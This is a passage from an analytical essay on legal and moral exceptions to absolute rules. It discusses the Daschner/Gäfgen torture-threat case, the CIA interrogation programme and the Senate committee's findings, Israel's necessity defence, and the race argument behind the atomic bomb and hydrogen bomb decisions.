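The Frankfurt Regional Court excluded everything Gäfgen had told investigators after the threat, but he confessed again at his trial and received a life sentence. In December 2004 the same court tried Daschner and the detective. It rejected their plea of necessity because the German constitution protects human dignity absolutely, with no balancing against other interests. It convicted both men but sentenced them very lightly, giving each a caution and a suspended fine, 10,800 euros for Daschner and 3,600 for the detective, payable only if they offended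 again. The judges accepted that the two men had wanted only to save the boy and that they were exhausted and under great pressure. They also counted in Daschner's favour that he had written down his order and his reasons for it the same day. He later became head of the police headquarters for technology, logistics and administration.

Gäfgen took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. The court's Grand Chamber held that the ban on torture allows no exemption, even to save another person's life, as Ast explains in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights*. The court classed the threat as inhuman treatment rather than torture. It also found that Germany had neither punished the officers adequately nor compensated Gäfgen, so he could still claim to be a victim. His murder conviction stood because, according to REDRESS's *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)*,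 the trial court had relied on his second confession and on evidence that the threat had not tainted.

Many people will feel that the Frankfurt judges got it right, because they said clearly that the order was a crime without ruining a man who was trying to rescue a child. The judges thought the conviction alone was enough to make the law clear, and perhaps it was for the first case of its kind. But the European Court was right to worry about the next one. A police chief who has read about Daschner's fine and his later post has less reason to listen to his heads of department. If every official can expect a penalty that he'll never pay, the ban will have much the same effect as a law that allows a necessity defence.

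The legal scholar Oren Gross wants officials to be much less sure of how they will be treated. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that in a catastrophe officials may break the law if they believe it necessary, but must then openly admit what they did and let the public judge it. The public might approve through an act of parliament, a pardon or a jury's acquittal. If it refuses, the official faces prison, dismissal or damages. Gross hopes this uncertainty will make officials hesitate unless the danger is overwhelming. The law itself stays as it was, so nobody has to stretch the word "immediately" to cover what happened.

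Daschner's note shows that an official can be this candid, but not that many would be. Under Gross's model, an official who confesses lets voters decide his career and perhaps his freedom, while one who tells nobody is at risk only if someone finds out. Voters are also poor judges of this kind of case, because they are the people the official says he was protecting, while the person he hurt is often a foreigner or a hated suspect with no vote. A frightened public will probably approve most of what it hears about, and each approval leads the next official to expect the same. Gross could reply that his model still allows prosecution, but that helps only where prosecutors are willing to act against public opinion, as they were in Frankfurt.

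### What else depends on the ban?

Jeremy Waldron thinks all such proposals underestimate what would be lost. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005) he calls the ban on torture a legal archetype, a rule that sums up the spirit of a whole area of law. Law uses force all the time, but it is not supposed to work by brutality, by terrorising people and breaking their will. The ban on torture expresses that idea most clearly, and judges appeal to it when they decide lesser cases about police beatings, forced confessions or prison conditions.

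When a suspect confesses after interrogators slap him through the night, his lawyer can currently argue that this is too much like torture. If judges could issue torture warrants, the prosecutor could reply that slaps are far milder than methods the law already permits.

In *Abu Ghosh*, Israel's highest court made the kind of comparison Waldron fears. The petitioner cited international decisions that had found methods like those he described to be torture. As Chachko explains, the Court compared his treatment with cases involving electric shocks, suffocation and hanging from a ceiling, found those far more severe, and concluded that the attorney general could reasonably say he had not been tortured. Yet Israel had not legalised torture, and the Court still called the ban absolute. The case supports Waldron on how lawyers reason from extreme cases, but it also shows that a ban can stay in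 place while the protection it gives weakens.

A sceptic can object that the law against murder has survived several exceptions. People may kill in self-defence, soldiers may kill in war, and some countries execute prisoners. The sceptic can then ask why one exception allowing torture to stop a nuclear bomb, passed openly by a parliament, would do more damage. Waldron can answer, as Shue and Sussman would, that a captive is defenceless and that torture turns his own will against him. This is a reason to think that torture is worse than defensive killing, but not that a narrow exception would spread. Whether it would spread is a question of fact, and some of the best evidence is what happened in Israel in the nineteen years between the first judgment and *Tbeish*. The defence at first covered a bomb that was certain to explode, and later covered a store of weapons with no known date of use.

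### Which design keeps the exception small?

| Design | How the exception spreads | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Prosecutors may quietly decline to bring cases. | The official lets people die or goes to prison for saving them. |
| Ban with leniency | Light sentences become predictable. | A cautious official may refuse to act, and one who acts has a criminal record. |
| Necessity defence | Prosecutors and courts widen its terms case by case, often on secret evidence. | Lowest for the official, who may go free. Prisoners bear the cost of his mistakes. |
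| Authorisation in advance | Permission becomes routine, and an institution grows up to use it. | A judge or minister may be too slow, or may approve on bad evidence. |

An absolute ban would best keep the exception from spreading if it were strictly enforced, but few legal systems punish a man who tried to save a child as they would punish a sadist, and it would be strange if they did. The realistic choice is about who grants leniency and how publicly. A ban with leniency seems to me the best of the four options, as long as a court grants the leniency after an open trial and the sentence is one that an official would want to avoid. In Frankfurt, everyone could read what Daschner had done and what the judges thought of it, whereas in Israel the decision not to prosecute comes before any trial and much of the evidence is secret.

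The comparison between the two countries is limited because they faced different threats. The Frankfurt case involved one kidnapper, while the Supreme Court of Israel recorded that terrorist attacks had killed 121 people in the two and a half years before May 1998. German courts might have found it harder to maintain their position under the same pressure. Israel's necessity defence may have widened partly because the bombings continued, and not only because its terms were loose.

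Still, there is reason to expect a real penalty to work better than a defence. An official who knows he will be convicted has to be very sure before he acts, and has to think the stakes are worth his career. If he believes that a million people are about to die, the prospect of a few years in prison is unlikely to stop him, and most of us would think badly of him if it did. So the ban does little harm in the case people use to argue against it. It matters most in smaller and more doubtful cases, where officials are also more likely to be wrong. Neither a penalty nor a warrant nor a defence can stop an official who is certain but mistaken.

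Sometimes a person will die because the police obey the ban. If Gäfgen's victim had been alive in a hut by a lake, and the police could have found him in time only by threatening Gäfgen, a force that obeyed the law would have let the boy die. Supporters of the ban have to accept this, but they can reply that the Frankfurt police did not know whether he was alive, just as other police forces will not know whether their prisoner is the right man.

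The hijacked airliner is a harder case for this design. Daschner needed only one detective willing to carry out his order, but shooting down an airliner takes a minister, a chain of commanders and a pilot, each of whom must decide within minutes to commit what may be a crime. If the government relies on them to break the law, any one of them may refuse. The German court accepted that risk because the alternative was a law specifying in advance when the state could kill its own innocent citizens.

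## What happened when governments acted on the ticking-bomb argument?

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used brutal interrogation methods on prisoners in secret jails between 2002 and 2007. Few governments that relied on the ticking-bomb argument have left such a detailed record, and Americans still disagree about what it shows. But even the programme's defenders do not describe a case in which interrogators found a bomb hours before it was due to explode. They defend a system for gathering intelligence, similar to the one that Israel's interrogation rules had produced.

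### The memorandum of August 2002

CIA lawyers began studying the law on torture before the agency held any detainees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) reports that in late 2001 and early 2002 they wrote that "a novel application of the necessity defense" could protect officials who tortured someone to save many lives. The CIA (2013) replied that this misreads a draft in which its lawyers called the defence novel to warn that no American court had ever accepted it.

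In March 2002 the CIA took custody of its first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. On 1 August Jay Bybee, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memorandum on how far interrogators could go. He read the American law against torture as covering only pain like that of organ failure or death. In the extracts printed by Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *Memoranda on Standards of Conduct of Interrogation*, he also argued that Congress could not stop a president from ordering interrogations in wartime.

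Bybee last considered necessity and self-defence as defences for an interrogator who had broken the law even on this reading. He reasoned that another attack might kill thousands of people, which would be far worse than anything an interrogator might do to one prisoner. The necessity defence would be stronger if officials were more certain that the prisoner had information, and if the attack was more likely and expected to kill more people. He thus applied tests of probability and gravity, but he offered no evidence on effectiveness, such as how often prisoners tell the truth under torture.

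The UN Convention against Torture rules out exceptional circumstances as a justification for torture. Bybee pointed out that Congress had left this rule out of the American statute, and inferred that Congress had meant to leave the necessity defence available.

Self-defence was harder to argue, since a man shackled in a cell is not attacking anyone. Bybee borrowed the threshold deontologist Michael Moore's argument that a terrorist who helped to plan an attack is to blame for the danger and so may have to suffer the harm needed to prevent it. This is close to McMahan's idea of liability, and neither justifies harming the prisoner if he is innocent.

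On the same day, Bybee signed a second memorandum, which approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah. They included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face until he feels that he is drowning. Bybee based the approval on his conclusion that none of the ten was torture, not on necessity. The necessity defence was a fallback in case a court disagreed. But like the Israeli government before 1999, he had offered it to an agency that was planning ahead.

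### What the Senate committee found

The committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records. They found that the CIA had held at least 119 people and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. At least 26 of the 119 were wrongly held because they did not meet the standard for detention in the president's secret order of September 2001. One was a man with an intellectual disability whom the CIA held to get a relative to give information. The CIA held two others only because a prisoner who had undergone the techniques made up stories about them.

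Twenty-six out of 119 is more than one in five, and those detainees failed to meet even a loose standard. The order covered anyone "posing a continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans, or planning terrorist activities. A person could easily fit that description without knowing where any bomb was, so the CIA must have been wrong much more often if the test is whether a detainee had that knowledge, as the ticking-bomb case assumes.

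The committee also found that interrogators usually began the techniques as soon as a prisoner arrived, although the CIA had told officials that it started with the mildest methods. Interrogators kept prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing. In November 2002 a prisoner died, probably of cold, after guards left him half-naked and chained to a concrete floor.

The committee found that seven of the 39 gave no intelligence, while other prisoners gave accurate information before the CIA used the techniques on them or without the techniques being used. Several made up information. The committee then examined 20 of the successes the CIA had cited most often, and rejected the CIA's claims about every one. In some cases it found no connection between the success and anything a prisoner had said during or after the techniques. In the rest, the CIA already had the information from another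 source, or had got it from the prisoner before using the techniques on him.

### The rebuttals

The CIA admitted that it had been unprepared, had detained some people on a flawed reading of its authority, and had punished too few of those responsible for failures. It also admitted that it had let the contractors who designed the techniques judge how well they worked. But it said that the worst abuses happened in the first few months, and that its interrogators gradually relied less on coercion from April 2003.

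The CIA rejected the committee's verdict on the 20 claimed successes. It acknowledged that it had misdescribed the effect of the information in one case and made smaller errors in eight others, but said its claims about the remaining 11 were consistently accurate. It maintained that all 20 supported its general claim that interrogations had produced unique intelligence that saved lives. It took no position on whether it could have got the same intelligence in other ways, which it called "unknowable".

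In *Minority Views*, six Republican members of the committee (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014) argued that if seven of the 39 prisoners who underwent the techniques produced no intelligence, then 82 per cent produced some, compared with 57.5 per cent of the prisoners who did not undergo them. They added that prisoners in both groups had made things up. They also objected that the majority ignored how strongly the CIA in 2002 and 2003 feared a second attack.

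The two sides gave these accounts of four of the best-known cases:

| Claimed success | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying José Padilla, an American suspected of plotting to set off a radioactive bomb | Abu Zubaydah told FBI agents about him more than three months before the CIA used the approved techniques. | Chambliss and colleagues: the CIA had by then kept Abu Zubaydah awake for most of six days. |
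| Capturing Ramzi bin al-Shibh, who helped to organise the September 2001 attacks | Abu Zubaydah's information had no connection with the capture. | Chambliss and colleagues: he explained how to find al-Qaeda members in Karachi, which led to the raids that caught bin al-Shibh. |
| Stopping a plot to bomb hotels in Karachi | The techniques played no role. | Chambliss and colleagues: the same raids stopped the plot. |
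| Finding the courier who led the CIA to Osama bin Laden | Much of the critical intelligence came earlier and from other sources. | CIA: prisoners' information showed which of bin Laden's many associates mattered. |

This dispute is partly about what counts as a success. The committee gave no credit for information that confirmed what the CIA already knew. The minority calls this a serious flaw, and it is one for judging intelligence work, because analysts often can't act on a report until a second source supports it. But the ticking-bomb argument requires that nothing except torture would have worked, so it fails if someone else had already supplied the information, however useful the confirmation was.

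The comparison between 82 and 57.5 per cent is weaker than it looks because the CIA did not choose the 39 at random. If it picked the prisoners it thought knew the most, they would probably have produced more intelligence under any kind of questioning. The minority concedes that these figures are a poor measure of the value of what prisoners said.

Its point about Padilla is much better, and it undermines the committee's claim that the information came before any coercion. But it also means that the CIA was depriving a prisoner of sleep in April 2002, more than three months before Bybee approved the technique. The programme's defenders can credit sleep deprivation with Padilla's identification only if they admit that interrogators used it without that approval.

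If the minority is right about Karachi too, Abu Zubaydah's answers on 20 August helped to stop a bombing. That would be a real benefit, and opponents of torture should acknowledge it. But the raids took place three weeks later, compared with the two hours in Levin's story. Other methods had time to work, though nobody knows whether they would have.

Former CIA directors defended the programme in the Wall Street Journal. In a passage quoted in MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), they wrote that the agency would never have focused on bin Laden's courier without it. They credited the prisoners as a group, including those who had not undergone the techniques, so the passage is better evidence for detaining prisoners than for using the techniques on them.

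The CIA never measured how well its techniques worked compared with ordinary questioning. Two senior officers who looked into it concluded that such a study would break the federal rules on experiments with human subjects. Strangely, these rules prevented officials from studying the techniques but not from using them.

The record also has gaps. The CIA destroyed videotapes of interrogations in 2005, and it kept almost no detailed records in 2002 at the prison where the man died of cold. The committee's staff interviewed no CIA officials because the Justice Department was investigating some of them, but the staff did use interviews by the CIA's inspector general. The CIA complained that the lack of interviews and the choice of 20 examples distorted the result. A later release of the CIA's response still has extensive redactions, according to The Black Vault's *CIA Reprocesses Detention Program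 Record Under FOIA*.

### How common was force in Israel?

Israel relied on the argument for longer, but much less is publicly known about its interrogations. Under the rules that followed the Landau commission's 1987 report, interrogators routinely used physical force. In 1995 Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said they had shaken about 8,000 prisoners. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, estimated in 1998 that the Shin Bet interrogated between 1,000 and 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85 per cent of them, or at least 850 people. This figure is uncertain because B'Tselem had no access to the Shin Bet's files and relied on official statements, lawyers and other human rights groups. But even if the true number was half as large, very few of these prisoners can have known about a bomb about to explode.

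The best available figures for the period since the Supreme Court's 1999 judgment are for complaints. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (2021), which brought the case, counted more than 1,300 complaints to the Justice Ministry since 2001. These had led to two criminal investigations, one of them into an alleged rape, and no indictments. Steiner, an Israeli human rights lawyer, writes that the authorities later closed the investigations in the two most serious recent cases, including that of Samer Arbid, whom guards took to hospital in critical condition after his interrogation in 2019. The number of complaints has since reached 1,680, still without an indictment.

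These figures don't show how much force interrogators use, because prisoners may exaggerate or invent complaints, and many who are abused may never complain. Thirteen hundred complaints in 20 years is about 65 a year. If almost everyone the Shin Bet abused complained, the number of victims a year has fallen by more than 90 per cent since B'Tselem's estimate. If only one in ten complained, there were about 650 victims a year, not much better than before. I suspect the judgment did reduce the violence, since it banned the standard methods by name.

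The 1,300 complaints are better evidence about accountability. Some were probably false, but it's hard to believe that none justified a trial. Prosecutors have said that many of the interrogators acted out of necessity, and nobody outside the system can check this.

Complaints seem to have risen sharply since the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Israeli human rights groups tell UN that Israel increased use of torture* reports 238 complaints about interrogations in two years, against 66 in the two decades before the war. The Shin Bet recommended an investigation in only two of the 238 cases, and neither led to an indictment. The 66 and the earlier 1,300 cannot be counts of the same thing, so the size of the increase is unclear. The number of prisoners also rose steeply. Public Committee Against Torture in Israel's *Ensuring such atrocities are never repeated*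 describes new military detention camps and restrictions on visits by lawyers, which make individual complaints harder to check.

### How an exception becomes routine

In both countries, the exception began to widen when officials described the threat more broadly. In the ticking-bomb case, the threat is one bomb. Bybee wrote that necessity might justify torture "under the current circumstances", by which he meant a war against al-Qaeda with no obvious end. If the threat is a whole organisation, any member may know something useful, and the emergency lasts as long as the organisation does. In Israel, the threat had widened from a bomb to a store of weapons by the time of the *Tbeish* case.

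The purpose of the questioning then changed too. An interrogator looking for a bomb needs one answer and can stop when he has it. The CIA used its techniques on some prisoners for days or weeks at a time to learn about al-Qaeda's members, money and plans. Chambliss and colleagues credit Abu Zubaydah with 766 sole-source intelligence reports. This may be evidence of his value, as they argue, but finding a bomb would not require that many reports.

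Under these conditions it is also hard for interrogators to know when to stop. If a prisoner gives no information, he may know nothing or he may be resisting. The committee found that officers sometimes objected to using the techniques on prisoners they had concluded were withholding nothing, and that their superiors regularly overruled them. After one wrongful detention, the CIA took no action against an officer because the director preferred mistakes that "over connect the dots" to mistakes that miss a connection. A frightened official will naturally feel this way, but he has little reason to make fewer mistakes because the harm falls on the people he wrongly detains.

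The methods and the legal reasoning spread to the armed forces. The CIA had adapted its techniques from a military school that prepared American personnel for capture by countries that ignored the Geneva Conventions. Two psychologists from the school's staff, who had never interrogated anyone, drew up the list and themselves used the techniques on prisoners. In March 2003 Bybee's deputy, John Yoo, sent the Defense Department a memorandum. He again argued that necessity or self-defence could protect an interrogator from conviction (U.S. Department of Justice, 2009). Margolis (2010) notes a newspaper report that a Pentagon study of interrogation rules had used the reasoning of the 2002 memorandum.

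By then, military interrogators at Guantánamo Bay had been using techniques from the same school. The military had its own access to the school, so the CIA was not the only source of these methods. In 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, was not just the work of a few soldiers acting on their own. It traced the methods through Guantánamo and Afghanistan. Some agencies resisted the CIA's program. The FBI limited its part in CIA interrogations, and the Defense Department refused for a long time to take the CIA's prisoners.

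Legal advice protected almost everyone involved. Interrogators and CIA managers could say that they had relied on the Justice Department's approval. The department's lawyers could say that they had relied on facts from the CIA, which they did not check. In 2005 Congress gave interrogators a defence if they had reasonably believed their methods were lawful, and in 2007 the CIA agreed to pay the legal costs of the psychologists' company.

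It would have been unfair to jail a junior officer for following written advice from the Justice Department, but the lawyers escaped punishment too. The department's ethics office found that the analysis in Bybee's memorandum fell short of professional standards. In 2010 Margolis, a senior department official, overruled the office's finding of misconduct and concluded that Bybee and Yoo had only shown poor judgement. A special prosecutor reviewed the cases of more than 100 prisoners and brought no charges. The CIA says it disciplined 16 people after internal reviews, but admits that it did not hold the programme's senior managers responsible in those reviews.

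Shue and Luban expected torture to need an institution and to become a practice, and the CIA's programme supports them. Shue might not have expected the CIA to begin without the institution. It started training interrogators more than three months after it began using the techniques. By 2008 contractors filled 85 per cent of the positions in the unit that ran detention and interrogation, and the psychologists' company had earned $81 million by the end of its contract.

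But the exception did not keep growing. The CIA had taken custody of 113 of its 119 known prisoners by the end of 2004, and it last used the techniques in November 2007. Leaks to the press, foreign governments that no longer wanted the prisons, and pressure from courts and Congress had made the programme very hard to run. This counts against the prediction that an exception will always spread, although the pressure that stopped this one came mostly from outside the CIA.

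### Has the norm against torture weakened?

The political scientist Ryder McKeown argued in *Norm Regress* (2009) that the United States had started to undo the norm against torture. Scholars had usually described how a norm takes hold, as campaigners persuade a few governments, others follow, and eventually almost nobody questions it. McKeown thought this could also happen in reverse. A powerful government challenges the norm at home, people begin to debate what had seemed settled, and other governments feel freer to ignore it. He thought the norm against torture might slowly disappear in this way.

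The first part of his account is well supported. Before 2001, no American administration would have openly debated how long it could keep a prisoner awake. But the Bush administration never claimed a right to torture, and it denied that what it did was torture. When Bybee's memorandum leaked in 2004, the White House quickly withdrew it. Officials who thought the norm was dead would not have needed the denial or the withdrawal. The withdrawal was partly for show, though. Gillman and colleagues explain that the Justice Department secretly narrowed the definition of torture again in 2005.

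American law has become stricter since 2001. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody and limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual. The CIA suspended its interrogation techniques, but in July 2007 the Justice Department advised that several of them were still lawful, and the CIA used them again. Congress passed a bill in 2008 to limit the CIA to the manual's methods, but President Bush vetoed it. President Obama imposed the same limit by executive order in January 2009.

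Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, warned in her foreword to its report that a later president could undo the order "with the stroke of a pen". Congress responded in November 2015 with a statute that holds every American agency to the manual. The Senate had voted for it by 78 to 21. In 2017 President Trump said he thought torture worked but deferred to his defence secretary, who disagreed, and the law did not change.

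The 2015 statute will probably be harder to evade than the 2005 one. Lawyers can argue about whether a method is "cruel", but they would find it much harder to defend waterboarding under a manual that prohibits it by name. However, the Defense Department writes the manual and can revise it.

I think McKeown was right that the norm was in danger but too pessimistic about what would happen next, at least in the United States. The rule recovered there, and a future official who wants to torture will find the law clearer than Bybee did. But he will also know that nobody who designed the earlier programme went to prison. The rule has recovered less in Israel, where the courts have widened the defence since 1999. It is very hard to establish whether other governments torture more because of the American example, since many of them tortured before 2001 and most hide it.

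American public opinion also shifted. Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and their colleagues reviewed American polls from 2001 to 2009 and found that a majority opposed torture throughout the Bush presidency, even when the question described an imminent attack. A majority in favour first appeared about six months after Obama took office. In December 2014, just after the Senate committee published its findings, the Pew Research Center asked 1,001 American adults about the CIA's methods. Fifty-one per cent thought the methods had been justified and 29 per cent did not. Fifty-six per cent believed they had helped to prevent attacks, which the committee had denied.

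The International Committee of the Red Cross found a similar change in other countries. In 2016 it asked more than 17,000 people in 16 countries whether soldiers could torture a captured enemy fighter to get important military information. Thirty-six per cent said yes and 48 per cent said no, compared with 28 and 66 per cent in 1999. The two surveys did not cover all the same countries, which may explain some of the difference.

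People may also support torture for reasons other than the ones they give. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and Avani Sood asked Americans how harshly interrogators should treat a prisoner, and varied the description of his past actions. The harshness people recommended closely followed how much they thought he deserved punishment. This supports Luban's suspicion that anger gives the ticking-bomb story some of its appeal. It may also help explain why the committee's findings on effectiveness changed so few minds.

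## What did "if we don't build it, they will" justify in the nuclear age?

The CIA claimed to be stopping attacks that al-Qaeda was already planning, whereas the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared a weapon that did not yet exist, a German atomic bomb. In 1949 some of them made the same argument about a Soviet hydrogen bomb. This race argument holds that a limit should give way because a rival who ignores it will otherwise get the weapon first. It was a good reason to start work on the atomic bomb, but it stopped applying before anyone finished one. Those who used it in 1949 were right that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb, but they probably exaggerated the danger of waiting.

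### A threat that does not exist yet

In the ticking-bomb case, somebody has already planted the bomb, and torture would stop the explosion. In the summer of 1940, the German army had already conquered France. A country entering an arms race does not yet face such a threat, and entering the race would not remove the threat if it came. For example, an American hydrogen bomb would not stop the Soviets from building their own. Supporters of the race argument therefore have to show that a rival's weapon is less dangerous to a country that built one first, or at least has one too.

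Building the weapon may also create the danger it was meant to guard against. A government that learns of a rival's weapons programme has a new reason to start its own. Each side can then cite the other's programme as proof that it was right to build, and neither will find out what would have happened if it had held back.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a weapon would do 100 units of harm if only the rival had it, 30 if both countries had it, and none otherwise. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to build the weapon if we do, the expected harm from building it is 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the chance that the rival builds it anyway is *p*, the expected harm from holding back is 100*p*, so we should hold back if *p* is below 27 per cent. But if we had other ways to deter the rival, its monopoly might do only 40 units of harm, and we should then hold back unless *p* was above 67.5 per cent.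 "They will build it anyway" is a claim about *p* alone, but the decision also depends on how much harm the rival's monopoly would do. The calculation also favours building, because it assumes that we would do no harm if only we had the weapon.

### The replaceable scientist

Individual scientists often use a simpler argument, that someone else will do the work if they refuse. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist uses the argument to justify taking a job developing chemical weapons, though he agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research. He is right that someone else would do it. Glover notes that this reasoning could excuse almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police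 torturer. Yet he finds it hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

The argument "if we don't build it, they will" is easiest to answer when the scientist's contribution is small but real. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a physicist who is one of hundreds working on a bomb can't treat his contribution as nothing merely because it is small.

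This does not answer a scientist whose replacement would do exactly the same work. Asking him what would happen if everyone did as he does, as some people would, does not answer him either. If the question describes his situation fully, it becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job *when somebody equally good would otherwise take it*, and the answer is again that nothing would change. Glover thinks ignoring how others will behave can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off that disarmed because every country ought to might be destroyed if no other country did the same.

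Side effects give Glover a more promising answer to the scientist. If the scientist refuses the job, he can do something more useful, while his replacement might not have done so. His refusal may make the work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can, he will have to lie every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Small effects can also build on one another in what Glover calls a spiral, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling it. But side effects do not always favour refusal, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by taking the job.

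People who find this intolerable may prefer what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people will probably suffer so that such a person can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, summarizes his position as the view that an act that really makes no difference is not wrong, but that acts which seem to make no difference often do make one.

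A scientist can excuse his work on a weapon by saying that if he refused, a colleague would replace him and his country would end up with the same weapon. A government can't use this excuse, because if it refuses, nobody builds its arsenal for it and the world has one arsenal fewer. A government that says "they will build it anyway" must therefore mean that two arsenals are better than one held by a dangerous rival, not that its own choice makes no difference.

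### The German bomb

In 1939 it was reasonable to believe "if we don't build it, they will". Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the previous December, Germany had many of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool that year, saw that a bomb might be possible and tried to put the idea out of his mind. In a passage quoted by The Independent, he later wrote that he had feared someone else would put it into practice, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur". He then decided that only a British or American bomb could stop Germany from using one. In the extract from his memoir in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he says he never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany.

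The German army started a uranium project in 1939, but by early 1942 it had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the work with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who gave it only modest support. German physicists kept trying to build a reactor but never got one to work. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics, thought the job too big for wartime Germany, or did not want to succeed. Germany gave up on a bomb just as the United States was committing itself to building one. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, in August 1942.

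The Americans did not know this, and we should judge their fear by what they knew. But they were slow to find out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not send the Alsos mission to investigate German science until late 1943. In November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found the papers of one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues in newly captured Strasbourg. They showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to getting one. It had not even built a working reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team had done in Chicago two years before.

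Rotblat was by then at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. According to Rotblat in *Rotblat Account*, Groves had said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but did not leave. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their project long before, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

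In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once Germany's failure to build a bomb was clear. The evidence for Rotblat's motives is mostly his own account, which he published forty years later. At the time, he told colleagues he was worried about his wife in Poland. He says the intelligence chief insisted that he keep his real reason quiet, which is plausible but means that few people could confirm it.

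Because of the secrecy, Rotblat's refusal couldn't influence his colleagues, which was one of the side effects that interested Glover. The refusal also made no noticeable difference to the date of the first test in July 1945, but it allowed him to campaign against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life with a clear conscience. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 with the Pugwash organisation, which he had helped to found.

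The scientists who stayed most often told Rotblat that they were curious whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral worries and were content to let other people decide what to do with the weapon.

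Carrying on over that winter was defensible, since Germany was still fighting and one set of captured papers might have been misleading. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the need to avoid losing a race no longer justified the work. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) says that the project had acquired a momentum of its own and that its scientists were already recommending more powerful bombs for after the war. On 31 May an official committee broadly agreed with James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, that America should work as fast as possible to stay ahead, while trying to improve relations with Russia. In August the United States used the bomb on the civilians of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though Japan had no prospect of building one.

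Churchill had also kept bombing German cities after the reason for it had weakened. The physicists had even less excuse for missing the change in their own case, because their reason was a factual claim about one rival and they had evidence that it was false.

### Should the United States build the Super?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The test shocked Washington, even though American physicists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need about five years to build a bomb. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei and might be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

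In October the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. Their evidence, as Galison and Bernstein describe it, was thin. They said that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements, and that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs would have every incentive to try for the Super. But Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 and was out of favour. Edward Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate, wrote that America's position would be "hopeless" if the Soviets demonstrated one first. John Manley of Los Alamos was more careful, saying Americans knew so little about Soviet work that they should stop assuming any timetable for it.

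The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made America's nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met in late October. None of the eight members present would endorse an all-out effort to build the weapon, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

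Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally, because it could destroy such a large area that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They gave two answers to the argument that the Soviets might build one. An American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the earlier sum, they were arguing that a Soviet monopoly would be little more harmful than both countries having the weapon. If that was right, even a high probability that the Soviets would build a Super was not enough reason for the United States to build one too.

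The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. Nobody could finish the weapon without testing it, and they thought American instruments would very probably detect a test. Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". That was a fair question for the majority, but it was much less damaging to Fermi and Rabi, who were not relying on trust.

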